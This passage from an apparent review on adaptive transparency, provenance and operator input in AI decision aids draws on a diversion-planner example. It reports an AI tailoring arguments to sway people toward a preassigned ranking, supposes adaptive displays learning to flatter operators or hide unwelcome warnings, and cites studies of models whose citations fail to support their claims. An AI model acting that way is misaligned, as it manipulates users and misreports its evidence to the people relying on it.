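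The weight ζ (zeta) sets how much good decisions count relative to quick ones. With ζ at 0.50, the controller never showed the thermal images because they took too long to examine. At 0.91 and 0.95, it showed them when the person probably trusted the robot a great deal.

The time penalties explain why it makes sense to show more to people who already trust the robot. When the robot recommended light armour, there was a 30 per cent chance that gunmen were present. Following the advice therefore brought an average penalty of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds, compared with 7 for heavy armour. Blindly trusting that advice lost time on average, and the images helped people decide when to reject it.

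*Adjust for Trust* (2025) starts from a nearly opposite hypothesis, that a system should explain its advice when trust is low. Both can hold, because the explanations in that work are arguments for the system's answer, while thermal images are evidence that people can judge for themselves.

Akash and colleagues tested the controller on 197 more people in two experiments. Constant high transparency produced the best decisions, and low and medium transparency produced faster ones. The controller's results fell between those two extremes on both measures, so it did not beat the best fixed display on either, but it let the designer choose a compromise. With ζ at 0.91, for example, people made better decisions than with constant medium transparency, but took longer.

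The model also does not account for differences between people. Akash and colleagues fitted it to people who saw one level of transparency throughout a mission, although the controller sometimes changed levels rapidly. They acknowledge that the model ignores any effect of these changes.

The choice of reward is another risk. This controller's reward is based on good decisions, but if an airline based it on acceptance of the planner's advice, the same optimization would select whichever display made pilots most compliant.

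### Estimates for each person

Jain, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, returned to the problem with a separate model for each person. In *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2026) had 20 people use an automated car in a driving simulator. Their method estimates trust, workload and perceived risk based on when drivers use the automation and on occasional ratings at junctions. It gives a range for each state instead of a probability.

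Different states mattered to different drivers, so a single rule would not suit them all. One driver, for example, tended to use the automation when perceived risk was below 0.3 and trust was above 0.65, on scales from 0 to 1.

For 11 drivers, the estimates agreed with at least 75 per cent of the drivers' own later ratings, but for two drivers they agreed with only half. Four drivers had perfect agreement, but for two of them the estimate covered more than a third of all possible values, which makes it hard to be wrong. Three drivers never changed their use of the automation during the first part of the drive, so the method had nothing to learn from.

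The method's most useful feature for a designer may be that it detects its own failures. When a driver's behaviour or rating is incompatible with the estimated range, the method marks the model as wrong and refits it at the next rating. A display could use the same signal to return to its default settings. Jeevanandam and Jain estimated the drivers' states but did not adapt anything to them, so it is unknown whether these estimates would improve a display.

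### Trading understanding against workload

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, measure the explanation instead of the person. They start from the fact that explanations group cases together, as "good weather" does for many different airports. Let X be the details of a case, Y the system's score for it and Z the group to which the explanation assigns it. The method looks for the grouping that maximises

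I(Y; Z) − β × I(X; Z)

I(Y; Z) is how much someone can learn about the score from the group, in bits. I(X; Z), the *complexity*, is how much detail the group retains. A larger β penalises complexity more and produces coarser groups. In their experiments, Sanneman and colleagues replaced I(Y; Z) with *distortion*, the average squared error when someone predicts the score from the group.

Suppose the planner is considering eight equally likely airports. At four of them, the chance of landing at the first attempt is 90 per cent, and at the other four it is 30 per cent. Naming the exact airport takes three bits. Saying whether it is "good" or "poor" takes one bit and still tells the pilot the exact chance of landing. Saying whether it is "north" or "south" is equally complex, at one bit, but doesn't help the pilot judge that chance if each half contains two good airports and two poor ones. A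 pilot who knows only the half would estimate 60 per cent and be wrong by 30 points every time.

To test whether an explanation's distortion and complexity predict what people experience, Sanneman and colleagues showed 45 people heat maps that divided a grid of reward and penalty squares into regions. People ranked what mattered in the grid less accurately when the explanation was more distorted (correlations of −0.83 and −0.97 for two kinds of grid). More complex explanations generally came with a higher workload, but this correlation was weaker (0.53 for one kind of grid and 0.23 for the other), and the second figure could be due to chance.

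In a similar task with colours, distortion did not reliably predict how well people chose a route, possibly because the heat map was separate from the grid where they drew the route and they had to translate between the two. This is a reason for a diversion tool to put its explanation on the map where the pilot compares routes.

Sanneman and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload, finding the complexity that corresponds to it and then choosing the grouping with the least distortion. A designer could set a lower maximum for the approach than for the cruise, but would have to measure it with operators at work, since the study's participants had no time limit and no aircraft to fly.

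Distortion is also an average, so it is a poor measure of rare dangers. Grouping one airport that has a closed runway with 99 good ones barely changes the average, but it matters a great deal to a pilot who picks that airport.

### Personal arguments and remembered preferences

Language models can also tailor an argument to the person. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three shares, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking assigned in advance. For half the participants, it framed the same evidence and recommendation around their circumstances and values.

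With the tailored argument, 59.2 per cent of people reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0 per cent without it. They also moved further towards the AI's ranking, but did not rate the AI as more correct or more trustworthy. They noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, but it evidently still had an effect. Matching the AI's style to the person's personality did not reliably change decisions.

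Several rankings were defensible, so the experiment can't show whether the decisions got better or worse, but it does show that tailoring can persuade people without giving them new evidence. A planner that described Cheyenne as the cautious choice to one captain and the quick choice to another could persuade both, whatever the actual reason it ranked Cheyenne first. It is safer to adapt the vocabulary and amount of detail to the person, and to give only the reasons used in the calculation.

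People's preferences are also a poor guide to what helps them. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 288 people judged loan requests with several kinds of explanation. They found counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the AI's answer, harder to understand. Yet these explanations reduced mental effort and increased reliance on the AI, particularly when it was right. A system that learned from users' ratings might have dropped them. The study suggests looking beyond personality when personalising explanations, and *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the most effective kind of support depends on the task. A diversion tool could therefore start from the operator's role and task, which do not have to be inferred.

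Some assistants now also store information about their users. Rahman and colleagues cite ChatGPT's personal finance feature, introduced in June 2026, which saves "financial memories" to personalise its answers. *Semantic Commit* (2025) presents an interface that shows users where new information conflicts with an AI's stored memory. Users can approve changes individually or all at once, and they valued the detailed explanations of conflicts. A dispatcher would need something similar, especially at a shared desk, where the stored preferences may belong to whoever worked the previous shift.

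### How adaptation fails

A display that changes unpredictably makes missing information ambiguous. If the storm warning disappears, the pilot can't tell whether the storm has moved or the system hid the warning because it detected that the pilot was busy. Johnson found that performance-triggered switching can erode trust and narrow people's attention when it is opaque or badly timed. Keeping each item in a fixed place and marking what has been hidden can reduce the problem.

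A system's wrong inference about the operator can be hard to spot, because the operator may never see it. A slow reply might mean that the operator is overloaded, thinking carefully or answering a radio call. If a pilot rejects a recommendation, the planning system would do better to ask why than to assume the pilot distrusts it and adjust its explanation accordingly.

An adaptive system can also learn to omit information the operator dislikes but needs, just as it can learn to agree with whatever the operator proposes. Suppose a captain dismisses ten crosswind warnings because the wind was within limits each time. A system that learns from dismissals would hide the eleventh, when the wind might be over the limit. The dismissals justify raising the threshold for warnings about moderate wind, but not hiding a warning that the wind is over the limit.

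### What must never be adapted away

An adaptive display therefore needs a fixed part that neither a preference nor an estimate of workload can remove. *I don't know anything about laptops!* (2026) recommends something similar for shopping advisers, which would vary the detail but keep a minimal explanation for everyone. For an operator responsible for safety, the fixed part should include:

- any safety limit that the recommended option exceeds or comes close to, with the margin;
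- any uncertainty large enough to change the recommendation, including missing data;
- the facts that would change the recommendation if they were wrong;
- anything the system has done, or is about to do, on its own;
- a sign that the display has hidden something, and a way to bring it back in one action.

How a system words its uncertainty matters. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports that telling people how confident the automation was did not help them use it more accurately when choosing between uncrewed vehicles. A specific doubt, such as "no current wind report for Cheyenne", at least gives the pilot something to check.

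The fixed part also has to be short enough to read at the busiest moment the operator is likely to face. If it is too long, the team should tighten the wording or remove other items from the screen before changing the limits.

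## Showing where information comes from and how good it is

A display can show the facts behind a recommendation and still leave the operator unable to judge whether those facts are right. Suppose the planner shows "Cheyenne: heart unit open". The pilot has good reason to rely on this if the hospital confirmed it ten minutes ago, but much less if it came from a directory last updated two years ago.

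For every input that could change the recommendation, the operator should be able to see:

- its source, meaning the person, sensor or database that first supplied it;
- its age;
- how reliable that source has been in similar conditions;
- what the system has done to it, such as averaging it or filling a gap;
- what the system left out, such as a report that it rejected or never received.

MITRE's general requirements cover much of this list. Users should be able to see the information sources, how certain those sources are and the time of the last update. Reliability also has to be reported for the conditions in which the system is being used. The guide gives the example of a targeting system that is 99 per cent accurate over land but misses 22 per cent of targets over water. An operator at sea who saw only an average would trust the system too much. Omissions are the hardest item to notice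 because nothing on the screen draws attention to them, so the display has to mark them.

The system also has to weigh its sources by quality when it calculates, which is a separate requirement from showing that quality to the operator. The planner might label the hospital directory "two years old" and still calculate as if it were certain. Or it might discount the directory without showing this to the pilot, who then notices its age and discounts it a second time. The display should therefore show whether the calculation has already allowed for a weakness. A tester can check the weighting without an operator, by lowering a source's grade and seeing whether the result changes, but has to check the display by asking operators what they concluded about the source.

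### Provenance records and time stamps

A provenance record is the history of a piece of information. The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV standard of 2013 represents such a history as a network of things, the activities that produced or changed them, and the people, organisations or software responsible. For the heart unit, the planner's record might contain the following (the entries are illustrative):

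| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Origin | Nurse at the Cheyenne hospital, by phone |
| Time of observation | 18:40 |
| Time of entry | 18:52, by the airline's medical desk |
| Reliability | Hospital staff were right in 48 of the last 50 checks |
| Processing | The desk shortened "open, but the specialist is on call" to "open" |
| Left out | How long the specialist takes to arrive |

The pilot needs to see only one line of this record at first, such as "hospital, by phone, 25 minutes ago", and should be able to open the rest with one action. Facts that the operator enters need the same kind of record.

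The display should show when the information was observed, because "Updated one minute ago" may mean only that the screen refreshed. To interpret that time, the operator also needs to know how quickly the information goes out of date. A runway length recorded last year is probably still correct, but a storm position recorded half an hour ago may not be. A designer can set a maximum age for each kind of information and have the display flag anything older.

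### Grading the source and the report

Intelligence services have long graded the source and the report separately. The British Admiralty developed the best-known scheme during the Second World War, and NATO adopted it. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, gives the labels that the US Army used:

| Source | Meaning | Report | Meaning |
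|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

Grading the source and the report separately lets a reader distinguish between a surprising report from a good source (A5) and a plausible report from a bad one (E2). In practice, analysts rarely use such combinations. Samet cites an Army field exercise, studied by Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968), in which fewer than half of the reports were graded. Of the graded reports, 87 per cent had matching pairs such as A1 or C3, and 74 per cent were B2. Matching grades may be correct, since good sources tend to send true reports, but the second grade adds little information if it nearly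 always matches the first.

The labels also mean different things to different people. Samet asked 37 Army captains, who were finishing an intelligence course, how likely a report was to be true if they knew only one of its grades. Their answers ranged from 40 to 80 per cent for "fairly reliable" and from 15 to 70 per cent for "not usually reliable". Individual captains gave much the same answers two weeks later. They also largely agreed on the order of the grades, so the labels convey which of two sources is better but not how good either is.

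Samet proposed replacing both grades with a single probability that the report is true. That would be less ambiguous, and a computer could use it directly. However, an operator who saw only "40 per cent" could not tell whether the source was poor or the report was implausible, which need different checks. A planner could calculate with the probability and still show the source's record as a count, such as 48 right out of 50.

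When the captains saw both grades, the report's grade mattered about twice as much as the source's. On average, they gave a report from an unreliable source a 75 per cent chance of being true if other sources had confirmed it, and an improbable report from a completely reliable source a 38 per cent chance. Confirmation made up for a very bad source, which is reasonable only if the other sources did not get their information from the same place.

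### Counting one report twice

Suppose the pilot wants to know whether Cheyenne's heart unit has closed for the night. Before any reports arrive, the chance is 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. A report of closure is four times likelier if the unit has closed than if it is open, so each independent report multiplies the odds by four:

odds after two reports = 1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4, or 4 to 1

| What the pilot has | Odds of closure | Chance of closure |
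|---|---|---|
| No report | 1 to 4 | 20 per cent |
| One report | 1 to 1 | 50 per cent |
| Two independent reports | 4 to 1 | 80 per cent |
| Two copies of one report | 1 to 1 | 50 per cent |

Someone is equally likely to forward a report whether or not it is true, so a copy multiplies the odds of closure by one, which leaves them unchanged. If the planner treated five copies as independent reports, it would calculate a 99.6 per cent chance of closure when the correct figure was still 50 per cent.

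Two reports can also share part of their evidence. For example, two nurses may have read the same rota, though one also phoned the unit. If the second report is then only twice as likely when the unit has closed as when it is open, the odds that it has closed become 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent.

The pilot can't detect the copying from the senders' names, because one message may come from the airline's medical desk and the other from a dispatcher. The system has to trace each message to its origin and show how many origins there are, as in "2 messages, 1 original report: hospital switchboard, 18:40". If it can't trace a message, it should display "may share a source". The pilot then knows that the chance is between 50 and 80 per cent.

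People are not good at making this correction themselves. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports four experiments in which people were as confident in a conclusion from one primary source as in one from several independent sources. This happened even right after participants had said that independent sources were more believable.

Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (2025), found that more exposure helps people discount a repeated source. They showed people invented social media posts about genetically modified crops, which cited either a different expert each time or the same expert repeatedly. After four posts on one side of the question, the two groups were about equally confident. By the tenth, confidence had kept rising among those who saw different experts but had levelled off among the others. A pilot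 is unlikely to receive ten messages about one heart unit, and the danger of double counting is probably greatest with two or three.

The wording of the display can help operators recognise independent sources. Connor Desai and colleagues cite earlier work in which independent sources persuaded people more only when the researchers strongly emphasised that the sources were independent. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) describes experiments in which participants were more convinced by true consensus than by false consensus once they learned that the sources had worked independently and used different data. The label "two sources: a call to the ward and the hospital's own status page" is therefore stronger than "two sources" alone.

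### Uncertainty displays and whether people use them

An uncertainty display should show whether the uncertainty could change the decision. If the planner estimates 44 minutes to treatment through Cheyenne and 50 through Denver, Cheyenne looks clearly better. If it adds likely ranges of 40 to 55 minutes for Cheyenne and 48 to 53 for Denver, the pilot can see that Denver might be faster and that Cheyenne's estimate is the one worth checking.

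Information about quality sometimes improves decisions. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, helped by an aid that was reliable on either 65 or 90 per cent of missions. The aid sometimes left out a hazard on the route or miscalculated its effect. Everyone saw the aid's scores for each vehicle, but half also saw which hazards it had counted and how much each had changed a score, so they could spot an omission by checking the map.

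People with this extra information decided faster and more accurately. Those with the less reliable aid no longer rejected good advice more often than those with the better aid. But the information did not stop people from accepting the better aid's occasional bad advice, probably because they had learned that checking was seldom worthwhile. A planner should alert the pilot to any omission it can detect, because a pilot who has seen it succeed many times may not check.

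People may also ignore a stated reason if the task is demanding. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, asked people to identify which of six moving ships was hostile. An aid highlighted the most likely suspect, and half the participants also saw a written reason for its choice. The highlighting improved accuracy and speed, but the written reason had little effect. Patton and colleagues suggest that people may not attend to such text.

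Displaying confidence can move trust in the wrong direction. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-written search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Some saw coloured highlighting on passages where the AI had high or low confidence. The highlighting lowered trust in both cases. Perhaps any reminder of uncertainty made people wary, even when the AI's confidence was high.

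The most useful display gave people something specific to compare with the map, much as NASA's planner let operators compare a recommendation with the weather broadcast. However, the two tasks differ too much for a firm comparison.

### How well AI citations support their claims

Language-model assistants often attach links to their statements, but a statement does not necessarily come from the linked page, even though the link can look to a reader like a record of provenance. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises work by van Dort and Heuss (2026), who examined the internals of a model that retrieves documents before answering. They found that the decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

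*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in assistants' answers. A substantial share of claims were supported only by a different page cited in the same answer. Others were supported by pages that the assistant had found but never cited, or by no page at all. A claim can therefore be true even though its link is wrong. A true claim with a wrong link may be enough for someone who wants a quick answer, but not for a pilot who needs to know how old the information is.

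*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the pages that models cite support the models' claims. The researchers gave 14 models 130 research questions, retrieved every page the models cited and had another language model judge each claim against its source. For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94 per cent of the links worked and at least 80 per cent led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the claims, depending on the model.

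When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links remained as good as before, so a reader who checked only that they worked would not have noticed the drop.

These figures may be too harsh. If a link came at the end of a passage, the method also applied it to the uncited sentences before it, though the link may not have been given as support for them. When the judge was uncertain about a claim, it counted the claim as unsupported.

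Figures for whole answers look worse than figures for single claims. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* also cites Wu and colleagues (2025), who found that 50 to 90 per cent of answers were not fully supported by their sources, though about 70 per cent of one model's statements were supported when it used web search. Part of the difference arises because an answer is fully supported only if every claim in it is. If each claim has a 90 per cent chance of support, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims has a 35 per cent chance of full support.

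Newer models still overstate what their sources contain. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gave six systems a set of papers and asked whether anyone had already studied certain questions. The systems claimed 38 times that a paper came close to doing so, and independent checks rejected 26 of those claims. When the systems checked the claims themselves, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 right ones. Having systems check their own claims is therefore worthwhile, but it misses some errors and removes some good citations.

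Some answers have no citations to check. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, gave no source for 327 of 3,481 medical questions in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). In *Sources of Truth* (2026), a study of mental health questions, consumer assistants gave no source in 7.3 per cent of answers. The versions that developers build on gave none in 19.8 per cent, largely because one model searched the web for only about half of the requests. A designer therefore can't assume that a model will cite sources as often inside a planner as in its maker's own app.

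A system that cites sources often can still be inaccurate, so its citations need to be checked. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots and found that how often they cited sources did not predict how accurate they were. GPT-5, for example, ranked second for citation frequency but fifth for accuracy.

### Who opens the links

People seldom click on the sources cited in an AI-generated answer. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Only about 1 per cent of visits to a page with an AI Overview led to a click on one of its sources. The study counted clicks on only the first three sources, but Google displayed those most prominently.

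People check citations more often in experiments, where they know they are being studied. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot. Those who received citations checked them in 9.8 per cent of answers, counting a mouse hover as a check. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. Even for the assistant whose references attracted the most attention, the students hovered over about 22 per cent of the references and clicked about 12 per cent.

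An operator responsible for a flight may check citations more often than someone searching the web at home, but also has less time to do so. Relying on the operator to catch bad citations would be unwise.

Citations affect trust even when readers don't open them. In Li and Aral's experiment, references increased people's trust in AI answers as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. Ding and colleagues found that random citations also raised trust, but less than relevant ones. Their random links came from other participants' questions, so people who looked at the address could often see that it was unrelated to the answer. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

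Ding and colleagues also found that people who checked a citation trusted the answer less. This does not show that checking lowers trust, because people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it.

### Telling good sources from bad

A model that cites faithfully can still choose a poor source. Ouyang and Narechania scored 1,517 references that the nine assistants gave in July 2025, with up to four points each for currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. ChatGPT's references averaged 15.5 points out of 20 and Hunyuan-TurboS's averaged 11.7. Qwen's scored second highest for authority but lowest for relevance and accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers gave invented references the lowest marks on both but judged their authority from the details given. An invented article attributed to a respected journal could therefore score well for authority, and might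 impress a hurried reader for the same reason.

A model may also find a good source and not use it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) examines why models with web search fail to use evidence they have retrieved. In one test, a model is asked for a citation to support a statement about which club a footballer plays for, and the statement sometimes names the wrong club. A planner's assistant could face a similar request if a pilot asked it to confirm that the heart unit was open.

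As with explanations, a designer can avoid some of these problems by leaving only the wording to the model. Ordinary software can attach the right provenance record to each fact, and the display can then show the source's own words next to the claim. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes a design in which clicking a citation opens a panel with excerpts from the page. With such a panel, the pilot could compare "open" with "open, but the specialist is on call" without leaving the planner.

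If a model has to weigh conflicting reports, the team should test whether it considers their sources. The tester can give it a recent call from the hospital saying that the heart unit has closed and an old directory listing the unit as open, then swap the sources. The model's answer should change, because it should follow the better source. The tester can then add three copies of the directory entry, which should not change the answer.

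## Letting the operator add facts, constraints and priorities

A pilot who opens a provenance record may find that Denver's medical rating comes from a two-year-old directory and is wrong. The planner will keep ranking Cheyenne first until the pilot can change something. The right change depends on what the pilot knows.

### Four kinds of input

An operator can contribute four kinds of knowledge, and each belongs in a different part of the system (the examples are illustrative):

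| Input | Example | What the system needs | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact about this case | A medical crew is waiting at the Denver gate | A field for the value, and a new calculation | Until the fact changes or the flight lands |
| A limit on acceptable solutions | No runway shorter than 7,000 feet | A filter that no score can override, and a message if no airport passes it | As long as the reason for it holds |
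| A priority among goals | Time matters more than usual for this patient | Adjustable factor weights, or a ranking of goals | This flight |
| A lasting correction | Denver's hospital has opened a heart unit | A change to the database, rule or trained model, with a review and a way to undo it | Until someone replaces it |

A limit is different from a very large weight. In a weighted score, an airport with a short runway might still come first because there is an excellent hospital beside it, whereas a limit on runway length removes that airport whatever its other merits. If the limits remove every airport, the planner has to report which limit excluded each one so that the pilot can decide what to relax.

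Operators don't usually say whether a remark is a fact, a constraint or a priority. "Not Denver" could mean that the runway has closed, that the airline forbids diversions there or that the pilot dislikes the traffic. If the reason was the closed runway but the planner stored the remark as a constraint, it would keep avoiding Denver after the runway reopened. A designer can prevent this by having the planner prompt for the reason, preferably with a few buttons.

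Under MITRE's general requirements, operators should be able to change default assumptions, guide the solution and ask what-if questions. In one example, the operator of a surveillance system marks the regions where stealth is critical and sets how much continuous coverage matters in each region. In another, the operator locks the parts of a plan that must not change, such as the location of certain equipment.

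### Correcting a value or changing a weight

Suppose the planner scores airports on medical care and time, each from 0 to 1, where a higher value is better:

score = weight for care × care + weight for time × time

The weights are 0.6 for medical care and 0.4 for time. Cheyenne has values of 0.9 for care and 0.6 for time, and Denver has 0.6 for care and 0.8 for time. A small nearby airfield can be reached sooner than either but has almost no medical care.

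| | Care | Time | Weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Weights 0.3 and 0.7 | Weights 0.6 and 0.4, Denver's care corrected to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheyenne | 0.9 | 0.6 | **0.78** | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Denver | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.68 | **0.74** | **0.89** |
| Small airfield | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.695 | 0.44 |

With the original weights, Cheyenne ranks first. Its lead shrinks as the weight for care falls, and the two cities tie at 0.72 when the weights are 0.4 and 0.6. If the weight for care falls further, Denver ranks first. Lowering that weight is the right way to change the ranking if the patient's condition makes speed more important than the quality of the hospital.

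But suppose the pilot agrees with the weights and knows that Denver's hospital deserves 0.95. Correcting that one value puts Denver first with 0.89 and leaves the other airports' scores alone. If the planner offers only weight sliders like those in NASA's planner, the pilot can still get Denver to the top by setting medical care to 0.3 and the other factor to 0.7. But that tells the planner that medical care hardly matters, which is the opposite of what the pilot believes. The planner also applies the new weights to every other airport, so the airfield edges past Cheyenne, by 0.695 to 0.69. At 0.2 and 0.8, the airfield would come first, with 0.78 to Denver's 0.76.

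The workaround also makes the record misleading. A designer who saw many pilots lower the weight for care might change the preset, when the fault was in the hospital database. Conversely, a pilot in a hurry could enter a false value for Denver's hospital to favor speed, and the next pilot might take it as fact.

### Entering knowledge in a form the planner can use

A pilot may know that a hospital has an open heart unit, but the system has to convert this into a number, such as a value of 0.95 for the hospital. Roth, Depass and colleagues (2017), in *Designing Collaborative Planning Systems*, faced this problem with a tool for planning military transport. Its simulation needed a detailed description of the cargo, but planners seldom had one when a request first arrived. The team therefore wrote utilities that turned rough information, such as the total weight in short tons, into the detail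 the simulation required. Such a conversion adds assumptions the operator never made, so the planning system should show them and let the operator replace them as better information arrives.

Ronald Scott and colleagues (2015), in a paper on making planning constraints explicit, worked on schedules for US military airlift. Hoffman (2015), in *Accomplishments of Naturalistic Decision Making Research and Applications to Emerging Defense Challenges*, includes the paper. It asks for three things:

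1. A set of constraints rich enough for planners to describe what they need.
2. A simple way to enter, see and edit them.
3. A scheduler that respects them.

The paper also gives a useful test of the first requirement: any schedule that meets the stated constraints should be acceptable to the planners. If a planner rejects such a schedule, some constraint is still unstated.

The first two requirements are in tension. Planners wanted to state conditions, such as stopping at a certain airfield only on flights heading east out of the United States, with another airfield as the alternative. They also wanted to apply one constraint to a whole group of missions. Scott and colleagues expected group constraints to be fairly easy to add, because the prototype already let users tag missions. Conditions were harder because the system has to handle geography, time and logic without making the entry form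 a burden. Nine practitioners who watched a demonstration of the prototype rated it highly for understanding and controlling the schedule. However, they did not compare it with another tool, and ratings of a demonstration are weak evidence of how well people enter constraints under pressure.

Several people may need to agree on priorities before anyone enters them. *Designing collaborative automated planners for dynamically changing environments* (Truxler, Roth and colleagues, 2012) describes a scheduler that shows total demand beside the available resources, so that different organisations can see which movements compete and revise their relative priority. An airline's medical desk and operations centre might similarly disagree about Denver, and a slider that only one of them can see would hide the disagreement.

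The operator needs to see what each entry changed. The airlift prototype listed the affected missions by type of change and showed each one's schedule before and after. Allen and Ferguson (2002) add that a plan should change as little as possible when someone adds a constraint, because a completely new optimal plan at every step confuses and frustrates people. However, a planner that keeps most of the old plan may miss a much better one, so it could offer the new optimal plan separately and let the operator choose.

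### When the planner has no word for it

Sometimes the operator knows a fact that the system has no field for, because the designers never thought of it. Singh, Miller and Reid (2021), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience*, studied this case with 24 people who supervised simulated drones photographing ships. In one task, the participants learned that fog covered part of the map. The planner had no way to represent fog, but it accepted limits on where the drones took photographs, so participants could rule out photographs in the foggy squares.

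The researchers wrote these instructions in linear temporal logic, which adds ideas such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The fog instruction becomes

always not (photograph taken in a foggy square)

with the squares listed by their coordinates. The planner's model of the world stays as it was, and only its objectives change. Singh and colleagues chose this route because they thought that rewriting the model itself would be too difficult and error-prone for operators under time pressure.

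People's instructions raised the expected return of the plans (a score for completed tasks minus penalties for actions) by about 10 per cent on average. Only nine of the 144 instructions failed to improve the plan, and one made it worse, because the participant had misread the update. The plans still scored about 8 per cent below the best possible ones.

The planner's results depended on how people phrased their instructions. In the fog task, many participants drew a route by hand that went around the fog, but told the planner only where not to take photographs. The planner then found a shorter route than theirs. In another task, the planner followed the instructions in a way people had not intended, and its plans scored lower than their own. Singh and colleagues believed that participants would have fixed this if they had seen the resulting plans, which is a good argument for showing operators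 the plan before acting on it.

The researchers translated each instruction into logic by hand, so the experiment leaves out the hardest step. The translation took about half an hour per participant, with no time limit. Language models can now draft such translations in seconds, but they can easily turn a fluent sentence into the wrong formula, so the operator still has to check the meaning. Calculation can also be slow; in one task, the average planning time rose from a quarter of a second to more than five minutes. The logic also encoded preferences, which the planner could break for a penalty, but a pilot who rules out a runway because the aircraft can't stop on it needs an absolute limit.

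### Explaining a correction to a learned model

The operator can edit the diversion planner's labelled value for Denver's hospital, but a trained model may have no such value. The usual way to correct a trained model is to give it more examples with the right answers. This is slow, and the model may learn the wrong pattern from the examples.

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) proposes that the system explain each prediction and let the user correct the explanation. Users should be able to make corrections directly in the explanation and undo them easily. The system should always act on these corrections and show even small effects, since people stop giving feedback if the system seems to ignore it.

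Their prototype sorted messages into hockey and baseball. It displayed the words it used as bars, and users could add or remove words or drag a bar to change a word's importance. Behind the bars was a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates how likely a word is in each topic:

probability of the word = (p + F) ÷ (sum of p + sum of F over all words)

F is how often the word has appeared in the topic's training messages. The other term, p, is a number of imaginary appearances, normally 1, which the user can change by dragging a bar.

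With this method, a user's correction can lose influence as the training data grows, even though nobody chose to weaken it. Suppose there are ten words with 40 appearances in total, and "goalie" has appeared once in hockey messages. Its probability is 2 ÷ 50, or 4 per cent. A user who raises p to 10 increases this to 11 ÷ 59, about 19 per cent. If the number of training messages then grows tenfold, and the counts grow with it, the same correction raises the probability only from 2.7 to 4.8 per cent. Kulesza and colleagues prevented this by rescaling p whenever the counts changed.

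The researchers gave 77 people half an hour to improve a classifier that had learned from only ten messages. Forty could label messages and edit the classifier's reasons, while 37 could only label messages. The first group labelled far fewer messages, 47 on average against 182, but added about 34 words each. Their classifiers were more accurate, with an average F1 score of 0.85 against 0.77. (F1 combines the share of the classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of positive cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) The first group also scored 52 per cent higher on a test of how the classifier worked.

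Labelling alone did better in one comparison. The prototype started with ten words, but when the researchers later retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, the labelling group's classifiers scored 0.94 and the others 0.87. Labels may therefore be enough when examples are plentiful and easy to get. Three people who could edit reasons labelled nothing, so the editing tools may have drawn them away from the useful task of labelling. The case for editing reasons is stronger for diversions, which are rare, and nobody can label 182 of them in half an hour. But a pilot may know much less about what predicts a successful diversion than most people know about which words belong to hockey.

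### Correcting what a neural network attends to

A neural network has no list of words with adjustable bars. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let a person mark the inputs that should not matter, and then trained the network with an extra penalty:

total loss = prediction error + λ × sum of (mark × sensitivity)²

The mark is 1 for an input that should not matter and 0 otherwise. Sensitivity is how much the network's output changes when that input changes slightly, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Training can lower the penalty only by making the network rely less on the marked inputs. The full version also has a standard term that keeps the network's parameters small.

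Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, used a method that works with other kinds of model too. When the model's answer is right but its reason is wrong, the system makes copies of the example, randomises the irrelevant part and keeps the label. If a model had learned to recognise storms from a logo in the corner of the radar image, the copies would show storms with many different logos or none, so the logo would no longer help identify a storm. Schramowski and colleagues (2020) applied this family of methods to plant disease. The networks had relied partly on the area around the leaf, and experts' corrections moved them towards the leaf itself.

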